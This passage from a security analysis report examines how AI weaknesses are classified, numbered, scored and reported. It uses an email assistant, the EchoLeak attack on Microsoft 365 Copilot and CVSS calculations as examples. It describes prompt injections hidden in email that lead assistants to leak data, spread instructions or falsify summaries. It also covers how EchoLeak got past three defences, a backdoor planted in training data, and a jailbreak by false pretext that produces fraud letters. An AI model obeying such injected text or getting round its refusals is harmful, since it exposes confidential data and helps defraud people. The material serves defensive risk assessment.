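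The weakness also has the four properties if the assessor places it in the system around the model instead of in the model. The company can specify that no message goes out unless an employee has approved it. The ordinary software that sends mail can enforce this rule. A programmer can add an approval step there and test it in an afternoon, whatever the model produces. Kawamoto and colleagues recommend several layers of such controls around a vulnerable model, using the ISO/IEC 27000 terms.

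An assessor who does not want to call the model's tendency a vulnerability could record it as a predisposing condition, because it makes harm more likely once the hidden instruction arrives and the threat event begins. The vulnerability would then be the permission to send mail without approval.

A new term for AI weaknesses would also cause practical problems. Contracts and laws such as the Cyber Resilience Act require suppliers to deal with vulnerabilities in their products. If the industry agreed to call learned weaknesses something else, a supplier could claim that those requirements didn't cover them. Suppliers haven't settled whether AI vulnerabilities are distinct from traditional software flaws, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, calls the question open. Suppliers who see no distinction can treat AI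 vulnerabilities as breaches of familiar security goals, such as keeping outsiders from running commands on a server.

This case is strong and right about the wording, but two of its arguments are weaker than they look. Attributing the weakness to the surrounding system works when the harm requires an action that ordinary software can check. But if the hidden text makes the assistant summarise an unapproved invoice as "approved by finance", the employee may pay it, even though the assistant has sent nothing and has used only its permission to read. Vassilev and colleagues list false summaries and hidden information among the demonstrated effects. No approval step in the mail software would catch these, so the model's own weakness still needs an entry.

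Classing the tendency as a predisposing condition has a similar drawback. Assessors rate these conditions by how widely they apply, and the tendency applies to every language model that reads outsiders' text, so a model that follows nearly every hidden instruction would get the same rating as one that follows very few. It also seems odd to deny that the tendency is a vulnerability when outsiders write hidden text specifically to exploit it.

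The drawback of the broad definition is that it covers almost every learned model. If sensitivity to small changes comes partly from the same patterns that make a classifier accurate, then an entry recording that a model has a weakness adds little to the fact that it is a learned model. The entry becomes informative only when the assessor adds which unwanted behaviour someone can cause, under what conditions, and how hard that is.

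### What each reading tells the operator of the email assistant

If one assessor uses "vulnerability" only for defects that somebody can locate and fix, and another uses the broad definition, their entries for the email assistant would lead the company to do somewhat different work.

| | Only fixable defects count | Any exploitable weakness counts |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities listed | Permission to send mail without approval | That permission, and the model's tendency to follow instructions in mail |
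| Treatment of the tendency | A standing fact to design around | An open entry with an owner and a date for the next test |
| Request to the supplier | None | Evidence of how well each version resists hidden instructions |
| Likely mistake | Nobody notices that a new version is worse | Somebody closes the entry after an update |

Both assessors would tell the company to withdraw the permission first. The narrower reading shows more clearly why this can't wait for a better model. That reading also fits the NCSC post's advice to rely mainly on safeguards outside the language model, and to consider not using one if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

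The post includes a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An outside sender isn't allowed to search the company's contract correspondence, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search it while reading that sender's mail. The rule makes the assistant less convenient, since an employee could no longer ask it to read a customer's message and find the relevant contract in one step.

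The company also has to apply the rule to the origin of the text, which may not be the account that sent the message. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious email instructs the assistant to send similar emails to all the user's contacts. If one assistant in the company obeys, other employees' assistants receive the instruction from a trusted internal address. The instruction would spread if the company trusted all internal mail. The company could instead use two models, one that reads mail but can't send it, and another that can send mail but receives only fixed fields from the first, such as a date and an invoice number. Passing on a free-text summary would be riskier because it could include the instruction.

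Under the broader reading, the company also has work to do on the model. It can ask the supplier how the model learned to rank instructions, mark outsiders' text clearly in the input, and send the assistant harmless test messages with hidden instructions after each update. It can also log the actions the assistant attempts. Attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, so a series of refused requests to forward mail may give the company some warning. These measures also offer some protection against the false invoice summary, which the narrower reading would leave out.

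The broader reading is therefore better for the company's records, provided that the entry for the tendency states that no complete fix exists. Without that note, someone could mistake a good test result for a complete fix. If the supplier releases a new version that ignores the hidden instruction in all 200 of the company's test messages, the head of IT can reasonably lower the severity of the tendency and record the date. But letting the assistant send mail without approval again would be a mistake, because an outsider can write a message that isn't among the 200.

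## How AI vulnerabilities are recorded, scored and disclosed

The head of IT's record of 200 test messages helps only one company. To warn other users of a vulnerable product, the security industry relies on public identifiers, categories and scores that it developed for software. AI vulnerabilities now go through the same system, though some fit it poorly.

### The usual route for a software flaw

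Suppose an outside researcher discovers the missing length check in the payroll program. Events usually go something like this:

1. **Private report.** The researcher tells the supplier and agrees to keep the flaw secret while the supplier prepares a fix.
2. **Identifier.** The supplier gives the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.
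3. **Category.** The supplier also picks a type from a second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A CVE number refers to one flaw in a particular product, while a CWE number refers to a kind of mistake that may occur in thousands of products.
4. **Score.** Someone rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
5. **Fix and publication.** The supplier releases a corrected version and publishes the CVE record. Customers compare version numbers and install the update.

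CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE numbers, and many are suppliers that number flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the authority closest to the product the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a body higher up decides. The programme has no disclosure policy, so researchers and suppliers agree between themselves how long to keep a flaw secret.

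### A vulnerability note about neural networks in general

In March 2020, CERT/CC tried to use this system for a weakness in machine learning as a whole. Its vulnerability note VU#425163 concerned neural networks that are trained by gradient descent and used for classification. Neural networks are the most common kind of learned model, and gradient descent is the usual way to train them.

According to the note, an attacker can always find an adversarial example within some distance *ε* of the original input, and can choose which wrong label the network gives it. This took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. The claim is too strong if *ε* can be arbitrarily small, because formal verification can prove for some networks and inputs that no change below a certain size alters the label.

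The note called this a vulnerability in the algorithm, whereas Ilyas and colleagues traced much of the problem to patterns in the data. The note's examples of harm were speech recognition that transcribes whatever the attacker wants, face recognition fooled by glasses frames, and a Tesla that changed lanes because of stickers on a closed test road.

Much of the standard form didn't apply. CERT/CC notified no suppliers, because the note was about no particular product. It left every CVSS field blank, so the page shows a score of 0, which readers could easily take to mean that the vulnerability is harmless. It knew of no specific practical solution, but recommended adversarial training together with ordinary layers of protection around the model. It warned that two other defences, altering the input before it reaches the model and hiding the gradients that attackers use, fail once the attacker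 knows about them.

The note probably reached some engineers who would not have learned of the problem from research papers. But it gave customers no product or version to check, and CERT/CC acknowledged that suppliers rarely disclose which algorithms they use. It was last updated in June 2020, so its advice on defences is mainly of historical interest.

### Which AI weaknesses can get a CVE number

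The CVE Program defines a vulnerability in two parts. The first requires a weakness in a product that can be exploited to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". This second part is close to CERT/CC's definition.

The rules mention AI only once, where they forbid authorities from deciding whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology. Several general rules matter more. An authority should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and should lean towards assigning one when it can't reach a clear decision. A model's learned tendency is therefore not excluded just because nobody can remove it.

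Other CVE rules exclude some AI cases. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique does not normally count as a vulnerability, so a researcher who only shows that a reworded instruction evades a prompt injection filter would probably not get a CVE number. Vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available shouldn't get one either. If the company built its email assistant purely for its own staff, the assistant's weaknesses belong in the company's records, not the CVE catalogue.

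The rented model inside the assistant is publicly available, so it is unclear whether the model or the application should get the number. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functions, the rules depend on whether those functions can be used securely. If they can, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own number. If they can't, a single number covers all the products. An authority that is unsure should number the products separately.

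Whether a language model gets a single number or each application that uses it carelessly gets its own depends on what counts as secure use. David C argues that a model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, which suggests a single number for the model. But the same post advises reducing the model's privileges when it reads outsiders' text, which suggests that secure use is possible and that the applications need separate numbers. Since the point is unsettled, the rules favour numbering the applications.

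In January 2025, the CVE programme's AI working group was drafting a document to clarify when AI vulnerabilities should get CVE numbers, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October it had a draft playbook, and minutes of that month's board meeting (CVE Board, 2025) record the group's similar view that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The board wanted the guidance to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

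NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case for this position. It sorts most proposals for model CVEs into three groups: flaws in the software that loads or serves a model, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviour such as memorising data. It argues that a model should get a CVE only if it fails at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem is specific to that model. Otherwise the entry would only restate that learned models are vulnerable to a known kind of attack. The post compares this with SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault is in the application that exposes it.

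NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a deliberately poisoned model. The altered weights are a specific file, so customers can check whether they have it.

The concern about useless entries is reasonable, and VU#425163 is an example of one. But NVIDIA makes AI chips and releases models, so it has an interest in who gets blamed. Its summary of the CVE definition leaves out the part about security policies. The comparison with databases is also open to David C's objection that SQL injection has a complete fix and prompt injection doesn't. And some learned weaknesses are specific to one model. If a supplier's new version follows hidden instructions far more often than the old one, customers would know from a CVE number for that version to avoid it.

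Researchers are still working out how well the catalogue handles such cases. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to sort entries from 2021 to 2025 into three groups, which were entries unrelated to AI, entries concerning the AI supply chain and entries involving adversarial attacks on AI. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* addresses a separate issue, and would give leading AI companies a role in numbering the many flaws that their systems may find in software.

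### Categories for adversarial inputs and prompt injection

A CWE category lets people count and compare similar flaws across products. According to a Cisco blog post on CWE version 4.15, an AI working group updated CWE-1039 as an AI-related weakness. It covers automated recognition that does not adequately detect or handle adversarial changes to its input. The same release added CWE-1426, which covers software that does not properly check what an AI model has generated.

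Version 4.16 of the CWE list added CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. This entry covers products that build a model's prompt from outside input without properly neutralising that input. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian made the original submission in June 2024, according to a copy of the entry kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The entry recommends testing a system with known injection techniques adapted to it. A design review can also find the weakness, but works best alongside such tests.

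CWE-1039 and CWE-1427 both describe poor handling of input, so they look like missing controls, as many of ENISA's 2021 entries do. Nobody can fully neutralise text for a language model, so almost any product that puts outsiders' text in a prompt falls under CWE-1427 to some degree.

Assessors don't always use the new categories. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, lists a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. But assessors gave the best-known prompt injection of 2025 a different label.

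### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found a way to get confidential data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Microsoft's office programs, by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. It closely resembles the attack on the email assistant. The email contained instructions that looked like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model followed the instructions. The model put confidential details in its answer in a form that caused the program displaying the answer to send them to the attacker automatically.

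The researchers got past three defenses that Microsoft already had against parts of this attack: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a restriction on which sites the display could contact.

Disclosure followed the usual route. Aim reported the problem privately to Microsoft in January. Microsoft did some initial work by April and deployed a fix on its own servers in May. On 11 June, Microsoft published the record as CVE-2025-32711 and Aim published its research. Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

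The number is assigned to Microsoft 365 Copilot as a service, not to the language model inside it. The copy of the record in GCVE (2025) marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service and gives no version number, so customers can't check their version for the fix and have to rely on Microsoft to tell them it has been applied. The GitLab record is more useful because it lists the affected versions, which customers who run GitLab on their own servers can compare with theirs.

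Reddy and Gujral mention changes only to the software around the model, not to the model's weights. Microsoft began stripping certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some contexts.

The fix therefore closed one route for data to leave, but the model probably still tended to follow instructions in retrieved text. If a researcher found another route, Microsoft could assign it a new CVE number, because the current CVE Program rules allow one for insecurity that remains after an incomplete fix. A customer who reads "fixed" in the record might easily assume that Copilot is no longer vulnerable to prompt injection.

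EchoLeak worked against a real product, but the only known attackers were the researchers who reported it. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate how much it differs from earlier attacks when they call it the first known prompt injection to cause actual data theft from an AI system in commercial use and describe the earlier attacks as largely theoretical.

The record's CWE category changed after publication. It was originally CWE-77, for command injection, according to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which tracks changes to the record. The copy at GCVE now lists CWE-74, a broader category for injection of any kind. Someone searching for prompt injections under CWE-1427 could miss this one.

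### Scoring a prompt injection field by field

A CVSS base score is calculated from eight fields. The table compares the values Microsoft chose for EchoLeak, as reproduced by Genevois Informatique, with those that *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) assigns to an earlier attack of the same general type. In both attacks, the instruction reaches the model through content that it retrieves.

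| CVSS field | What it records | EchoLeak (Microsoft) | Earlier indirect injection (Mansour Bahar and Wazan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How far away the attacker can be | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low | High |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs first | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else has to take part | None | Required |
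| Scope | Whether the harm goes beyond the vulnerable part | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | Harm from disclosure | High | Low |
| Integrity | Harm from alteration | Low | High |
| Availability | Harm from loss of service | None | None |
| **Base score** | | **9.3 (critical)** | **5.9 (medium)** |

The attack vector and the privileges are easy, because anyone can send an email. The others take more thought.

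**Attack complexity.** A model may follow an instruction hidden in an email on one occasion and ignore it on the next. CVSS has no field for this randomness. A rating of "high" seems right if the attacker can't control whether the model follows the instruction, but "low" is also defensible because sending another email takes almost no effort.

**User interaction.** People call EchoLeak "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment, although they must ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. Microsoft evidently treated this as normal use of the product.

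The scope has changed if the vulnerable part is the model and the harm falls on files held elsewhere. It arguably hasn't changed if the vulnerable part is Copilot as a whole, including its access to those files.

**Confidentiality and integrity.** The harm from disclosure depends mostly on what the assistant can read. The same model's confidentiality impact could be rated "high" in a product with access to every mailbox and "none" in one that reads only public web pages. Integrity is difficult to score because a hidden instruction always alters the model's answer, and an assessor has to decide whether that counts as altering data.

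The formula turns each choice into a number. In CVSS 3.1, the first four fields for EchoLeak give an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. The three harms combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0), or about 0.66, and the formula for a changed scope converts this to about 4.7. The sum of 3.9 and 4.7, multiplied by 1.08 and rounded up, is 9.3.

If an assessor changes only attack complexity to "high" and user interaction to "required", the score falls to 6.9 and the severity rating drops from critical to medium, even though the attack and the model are the same.

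Published copies of the record give different severity scores. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) attributes a 7.5 to the US National Vulnerability Database, with unchanged scope and no harm to integrity. But Enginsight's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 9.3 from both Microsoft and NIST, which runs that database. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also gives 9.3. The 7.5 may be an assessment from a different date or an error in the copy, though a careful assessor could reach it.

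Microsoft also filled in three optional fields, which lower the score to 8.1. They record that exploit code was unproven, an official fix existed and the report was confirmed. Here too, "official fix" is accurate for the leak but not for the model tendency that made the leak possible.

### Whether existing scores can tell attacks apart

Mansour Bahar and Wazan examined whether scoring systems designed for software are useful for ranking attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks from research papers, eight in each of seven groups. Two groups were jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its restrictions, one with access to the model's internals and one without. The other five were prompt injection, evasion, model theft, inference of training data, and poisoning.

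The researchers scored every attack with four systems: CVSS, DREAD, OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. DREAD averages five ratings out of ten. OWASP Risk Rating combines ratings of the attacker, the weakness and the harm, and SSVC sorts vulnerabilities by how urgently someone should act. The researchers expected scoring by hand to take months or years, so they had three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) propose the values. They averaged these values and checked the reasoning behind them.

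Many fields hardly varied. Among the CVSS fields, only attack complexity varied much, and the attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. Whether a proof of concept has been published is a factor in SSVC, and one had been for 53 of the attacks. In five of the seven groups, the DREAD rating for damage had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 10%. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for these attacks.

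The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. A field that never varies can still be correct, and most people do reach language models over a network. The final CVSS scores also varied more than the individual fields suggest, with the eight prompt injections ranging from 5.9 (medium) to 9.3 (critical). The study scored techniques from research papers, whereas a CVSS score normally describes a flaw in a particular product. Without a product, nobody can say what data the attacker could reach, so it isn't surprising that the harm fields were similar within each group.

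The use of AI models to assign the scores is another reason for caution. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested the models on nine software vulnerabilities that already had official scores, and described the results as closely aligned. The models matched all the official CVSS values for seven of the nine vulnerabilities, but all the official SSVC values for only one. The vulnerabilities date from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have seen the official CVSS values in their training data. During the main study, GPT-4o at first gave two different attacks identical scores, and changed them when the researchers asked for separate evaluations.

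Human assessors also revise their ratings. According to Genevois Informatique, the US agency CISA first rated EchoLeak's technical impact in SSVC as "partial". Three days later, the GCVE record listed it as "total".

### What a score designed for AI would need

Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggested what a new score should include, but did not design one. They wanted fields for harms such as misinformation, biased output and loss of trust, and for context, such as whether a model was trained on sensitive personal data. They also wanted the score to include the attack's success rate and to use finer levels for fields like attack complexity.

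New harm fields would cover cases that CVSS largely misses, such as a hiring system that an attacker has made unfair, but they would be harder to fill in consistently. Two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a file leaked than on how much trust a company lost. Finer levels would spread the scores out, though this helps only if assessors can tell the levels apart. The suggestions about context also need evidence. The paper states that larger models are more susceptible to attack, but its experiment did not test this.

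The success rate would probably be the most useful addition, because an attack may work on a model only some of the time. But a rate applies only to a particular test. Mansour Bahar and Wazan point out that a jailbreak may fail on a single query but succeed over several attempts. The rate may also change when the supplier updates the model, while a CVE record can keep the same score for years. It would be safer to publish the rate beside the score, with the date, the model version and the number of attempts.

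### The EU's database and reporting duty

ENISA runs the European Vulnerability Database, as the NIS 2 Directive requires. Entries have their own numbers alongside the CVE numbers. EchoLeak is EUVD-2025-18114, according to Enginsight. The extra number makes the flaw easier to trace in Europe but doesn't fix any of the problems in the original CVE record.

From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers that learn of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product to send ENISA and a national response team an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. "Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. EchoLeak would not have met this definition, because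 only researchers are known to have exploited it.

The duty can probably cover a model's learned behaviour, since the Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility". It is less clear how a manufacturer should report such behaviour. If attackers use hidden instructions against the same assistant every week, the manufacturer could treat each successful technique as a new vulnerability or treat them all as one that it has already reported. Reporting each technique could produce a very large number of notifications, but grouping them could leave the authorities unaware of a much more serious attack. The deadline for the final report is easier to apply, because a new filter or tighter permissions can count as a remedy even if the model still tends to follow hidden instructions.

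The Act also covers a manufacturer's remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. An assistant built into an installed mail program is therefore likely to be covered, but a service that people use only through a website may not be.

The company that built an email assistant for its own staff has not put a product on the market, so it would have no duty to report under this Act if an outsider used a hidden instruction to steal its contract papers. It might have a duty under the GDPR if the papers contained personal data. The supplier of the rented model might never hear of the attack unless the company told it.

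## What impact means and whose harm counts

If an attacker steals a customer's medical letter from a company's mailbox, the customer may suffer far more than the company. The definition of impact that the assessor uses determines whether the customer's harm counts in the assessment. NIST's definitions usually include people outside the organisation, while ISO and IEC refer to an organisation's objectives. Neither approach works well when somebody gets an AI system to help them hurt someone else.

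### NIST's impact and ISO's consequence

NIST's glossary page for "impact" has two main wordings. One describes the magnitude of harm, and the other describes an effect on possible victims, which it lists. Some versions of the second also mention privacy. The first edition of ISO/IEC 27005, *Information technology — Security techniques — Information security risk management* (2008), defined "impact". The second edition (ISO/IEC, 2011) defined "consequence" instead.

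| Document | Term and meaning | Whose harm counts | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-60 | Impact: the magnitude of harm | Not stated | Unauthorised disclosure, modification or destruction of information, or loss of information or of a system's availability |
| NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5 | Impact: the effect | The organisation's operations and assets, individuals, other organisations or the nation | A loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability |
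| NIST SP 800-37 Revision 2, part on privacy | Impact: adverse effects | Individuals | A system processes their personal information |
| ISO/IEC 27005:2008 | Impact: an adverse change to the level of business objectives achieved | The organisation | Not stated |
| ISO/IEC 27005:2011 | Consequence: the outcome of an event affecting objectives | Whoever has the objectives, normally the organisation | Any event |

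Suppose the email assistant forwards the contract correspondence to a rival, who uses it to underbid the company. The correspondence also contains a business partner's confidential prices, so the partner loses money. Under SP 800-53, the partner's loss counts because the partner is another organisation. Under the ISO/IEC wording, it counts only if it affects the company's objectives, for example because the partner sues. The company can make protecting its partners one of its objectives, but the definition does not require this.

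The two vocabularies also use "consequence" slightly differently. In SP 800-60, harm results from the consequences of a disclosure, so the rival's knowledge of the prices would be a consequence and the lost money would be the impact. ISO and IEC use "consequence" for both, and a note in the 2011 edition adds that initial consequences can escalate through knock-on effects.

### How the word "impact" faded from ISO/IEC 27005

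The 2008 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 defined "impact", but its note on measuring risk used the word "consequence", which had no entry. The 2011 edition dropped the entry for impact and took its definition of consequence from ISO Guide 73. A consequence can be good or bad, but a note explains that in information security it is usually negative.

The word "impact" remained in some headings. The 2011 edition had a clause on "impact criteria" and another on the "assessment of consequences". ISO/IEC (2018) kept the clause on impact criteria in the third edition, but ISO/IEC (2022) used "consequences" in the headings of the fourth.

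ENISA still uses the definition of impact from the first edition of ISO/IEC 27005, published in 2008. In their toolbox for the agency, Papadatos and colleagues repeat it word for word: an "adverse change to the level of business objectives achieved". ISO and IEC dropped this definition from the standard in 2011. The toolbox lists "consequence" separately, with the newer ISO wording.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

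Most of NIST's definitions connect impact with the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the same three properties that the toolbox uses to value assets. The toolbox defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. US federal standards take their definitions from a statute, in which integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, including protecting personal privacy.

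The two definitions of integrity can lead to different conclusions about a learned model. If concept drift makes a spam filter's labels inaccurate, its integrity is arguably reduced under the toolbox's wording. Its integrity is intact under the US wording, because nobody has modified anything improperly.

### How FIPS 199 rates the three properties

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, has federal agencies rate the potential impact of losing each property as low, moderate or high. The ratings describe how bad a loss would be, regardless of how likely it is.

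| Level | Adverse effect | The organisation's main functions | Damage and financial loss | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Noticeably less effective | Minor | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Significantly less effective | Significant | Significant, but no loss of life or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | At least one has stopped | Major | Severe, including loss of life or life-threatening injury |

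The impact levels are safer to quote from FIPS 199 itself than from NIST's glossary. One glossary entry for high impact, which NIST took from a later report, describes the effect on an organisation's functions in the words FIPS 199 uses for moderate impact. Clayton State University's *fips 199*, a summary of the standard, correctly places those words under moderate.

FIPS 199 also covers fewer kinds of victim than the newer definitions. It includes only harm to the organisation's operations and assets and to individuals, so the business partner's loss would count only if it also hurt the company or a person. Adapted versions, such as the one on the glossary page *low impact*, add other organisations and national interests.

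An agency first rates each type of information in a system. The system then gets the highest rating of any type it contains, according to Route Fifty's *NIST completes new security standard* (2003), a press report from a few months before the final text. The company is not a federal agency, but it could rate its email assistant in the same way:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
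|---|---|---|---|
| Contract correspondence | High | Moderate | Low |
| Other mail | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| System prompt | Low | Moderate | Low |
| **Email assistant as a whole** | **High** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** |

Each entry in the last row is the highest in its column. This is cautious but reasonable, because an outsider who takes control of the assistant can reach everything the assistant can read. The company can easily reduce the potential impact by moving the contract correspondence to a mailbox that the assistant can't open, which lowers the assistant's confidentiality rating to moderate.

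The three levels take little account of how many people are harmed. Minor harm to one customer and minor harm to a million customers both fit the description of low impact. This matters for AI because a supplier may run the same model for millions of people, so a small fault can reach all of them.

### ENISA's five-level scale

The toolbox has a more detailed scale, and each level has several criteria, including lost money, leaked information, corrupted data, downtime, damaged reputation and legal penalties. The table shows the financial criterion and the examples that seem to describe effects on a person. The third column applies the percentages to a company with an annual turnover of €20 million.

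| Level | Loss as a share of annual turnover or budget | Loss for the example company | Example of an effect on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | More than 5% | More than €1 million | Death, or being unable to work |
| High | 2% to 5% | €400,000 to €1 million | A ban by a bank |
| Moderate | 0.05% to 2% | €10,000 to €400,000 | Denial of access to a commercial service |
| Low | 0.01% to 0.05% | €2,000 to €10,000 | Wasted time |
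| Very low | 0.01% or less | €2,000 or less | None given |

The bands differ a lot in width. The top of the moderate band is 40 times its bottom, so losses of €15,000 and €350,000 get the same rating. The top of the high band is only two and a half times its bottom.

Percentages let large and small organisations compare ratings, but they give the same loss very different ratings depending on the organisation's size. A loss of €500,000 is high for the example company but very low for one with a turnover of €5 billion.

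The impact scale is broader than the toolbox's definition of impact. It gives someone's death as an example at the highest level, even though a death need not change the level of business objectives achieved. The scale is closer to the toolbox's definition of asset value, which also counts harm to data protection. An assessor should therefore check all the criteria and use the highest level that any of them reaches.

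### ENISA's links to safety, explainability and other properties

In its 2020 report on AI, ENISA recorded how each threat affects the three basic properties, then used simple rules to derive the effects on its additional properties. The rules for five of them are:

| Property | May suffer after a loss of | ENISA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Integrity and availability | None given |
| Safety | Integrity or availability | The system may not operate properly |
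| Transparency | Any of the three | It is harder to disclose why and how the system behaved as it did |
| Explainability | Any of the three | It is harder to work out a proper explanation of the behaviour |
| Accountability | Integrity | It is harder to attribute verified actions to those responsible |

The rule for safety works well on one of ENISA's examples. An attacker plants pictures with a certain pixel pattern and the label "policeman" in the training data for a surveillance camera. Later, the attacker walks past the camera with a gun, wearing the pattern on a T-shirt, and no alarm goes off. ENISA lists this as a loss of integrity, so the rule predicts a possible loss of safety, which is clearly right for anyone nearby.

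The rule for explainability works less well. One threat on ENISA's list includes gaining access to a model's parameter values, which ENISA records as a loss of confidentiality, so under the rule explainability may suffer. But if a thief copies these values from a bank's cheque-reading model, the bank still has its own copy and can explain the model's decisions as well as before. An outsider who studies the stolen copy might even understand the model better than before.

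There may be an indirect link, because a bank that fears theft might publish less about how its model works. But in that case the bank's effort to protect confidentiality is the direct cause of the reduced transparency. ENISA notes elsewhere that attackers can use public information about a model to tailor their attacks, so confidentiality and transparency sometimes conflict.

The rules also can't show that a property is intact. A large neural network may be impossible to explain from the start, even if nobody has stolen, altered or interrupted anything. The table is a useful list of effects to check for after an incident, but an assessor who cares about explainability has to rate it separately.

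### When the model's help does the harm

A fraudster wants letters that imitate a bank's style and trick pensioners into transferring their savings. The supplier of a popular chatbot has trained its model to refuse such requests, but the model writes the letters when the fraudster claims to be preparing a course for bank staff. The letters cost 400 pensioners €2,000 each, or €800,000 in total.

The supplier's security team would struggle to find a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Nobody has read data without permission. The refusal might count as an "authorised restriction" on disclosure, but the letters are new text, not a secret the supplier was keeping. The weights, the system prompt and the stored data are unchanged, and the chatbot has stayed online.

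The case for a loss of integrity is stronger if the word also covers the model's behaviour, because the supplier meant the model to refuse and somebody manipulated it into complying. Assessors already stretch integrity in this way for adversarial examples, where the weights don't change either. However, an adversarial example makes a model give a wrong answer, while the letters were accurate imitations and exactly what the user asked for.

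NIST's broader definition of impact includes harm to individuals, so the pensioners could count as victims, but only if the harm follows from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its wording on privacy doesn't require such a loss, but it applies only to people whose personal information the system processes, and the chatbot may not have processed any about these pensioners. The ISO/IEC definition covers the outcome of any event, but only if that outcome affects the supplier's objectives.

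ENISA's 2020 report separates the malicious use of AI from the security of AI. Malicious use includes attacks that subvert an existing AI system and attacks made more effective by AI, and the fraudster has done both. The 2023 toolbox lists "misuse" as a threat, but there it means using an organisation's systems for unplanned, typically personal purposes, such as games.

NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks on learned models, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists four possible goals for attackers of generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). Three correspond roughly to the traditional properties: disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. The fourth is enabling misuse, in which an attacker deliberately gets around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use, such as those meant to prevent output that could harm others. The fraudster's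 conversation with the chatbot fits this category well.

The owner's restrictions determine what counts as misuse in this sense. If the supplier had never trained its model to refuse, the fraudster would have had no restriction to get around. The same letters would then not count as the result of an attack, though the pensioners would have lost just as much. The category is still useful to a security team, which can test whether a restriction holds, but the category can't replace an estimate of the harm.

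### Impact on people and society

In AI governance, "impact" often has a wider meaning that doesn't require an attacker or a security failure. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and societies. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, and treats impacts as positive, negative or both. A hiring system that works exactly as its developers intended can have a large impact in this sense by helping some applicants and excluding others.

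ISO's "consequence" can also be positive, so the main difference is who must be affected. A company using ISO/IEC 27005 starts from its own objectives, while one using ISO/IEC 42005 starts from the people its system affects, including those who have never used it.

The term "impact assessment" can mislead a buyer. In the 2008 and 2011 editions of ISO/IEC 27005, an annex on valuing assets has a part called "Impact assessment", which concerns effects on the organisation. ISO/IEC 42005 uses nearly the same phrase for a study of effects on people. A company that asks a consultant for an "AI impact assessment" should therefore specify whether it wants to assess effects on the organisation or on people.

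### One fraud under both senses

Suppose the chatbot's supplier has an annual turnover of €2 billion. Its assessors could rate the fraud in two ways:

| | Organisational sense | Societal sense |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | The supplier | The pensioners, their families, the bank's other customers and the chatbot's honest users |
| Loss | At most €800,000 if the supplier repaid everyone, or 0.04% of its turnover | €2,000 for each of 400 people, some of whom may have few other savings |
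| Wider effects | Some media criticism | Customers may stop trusting genuine letters from their bank |
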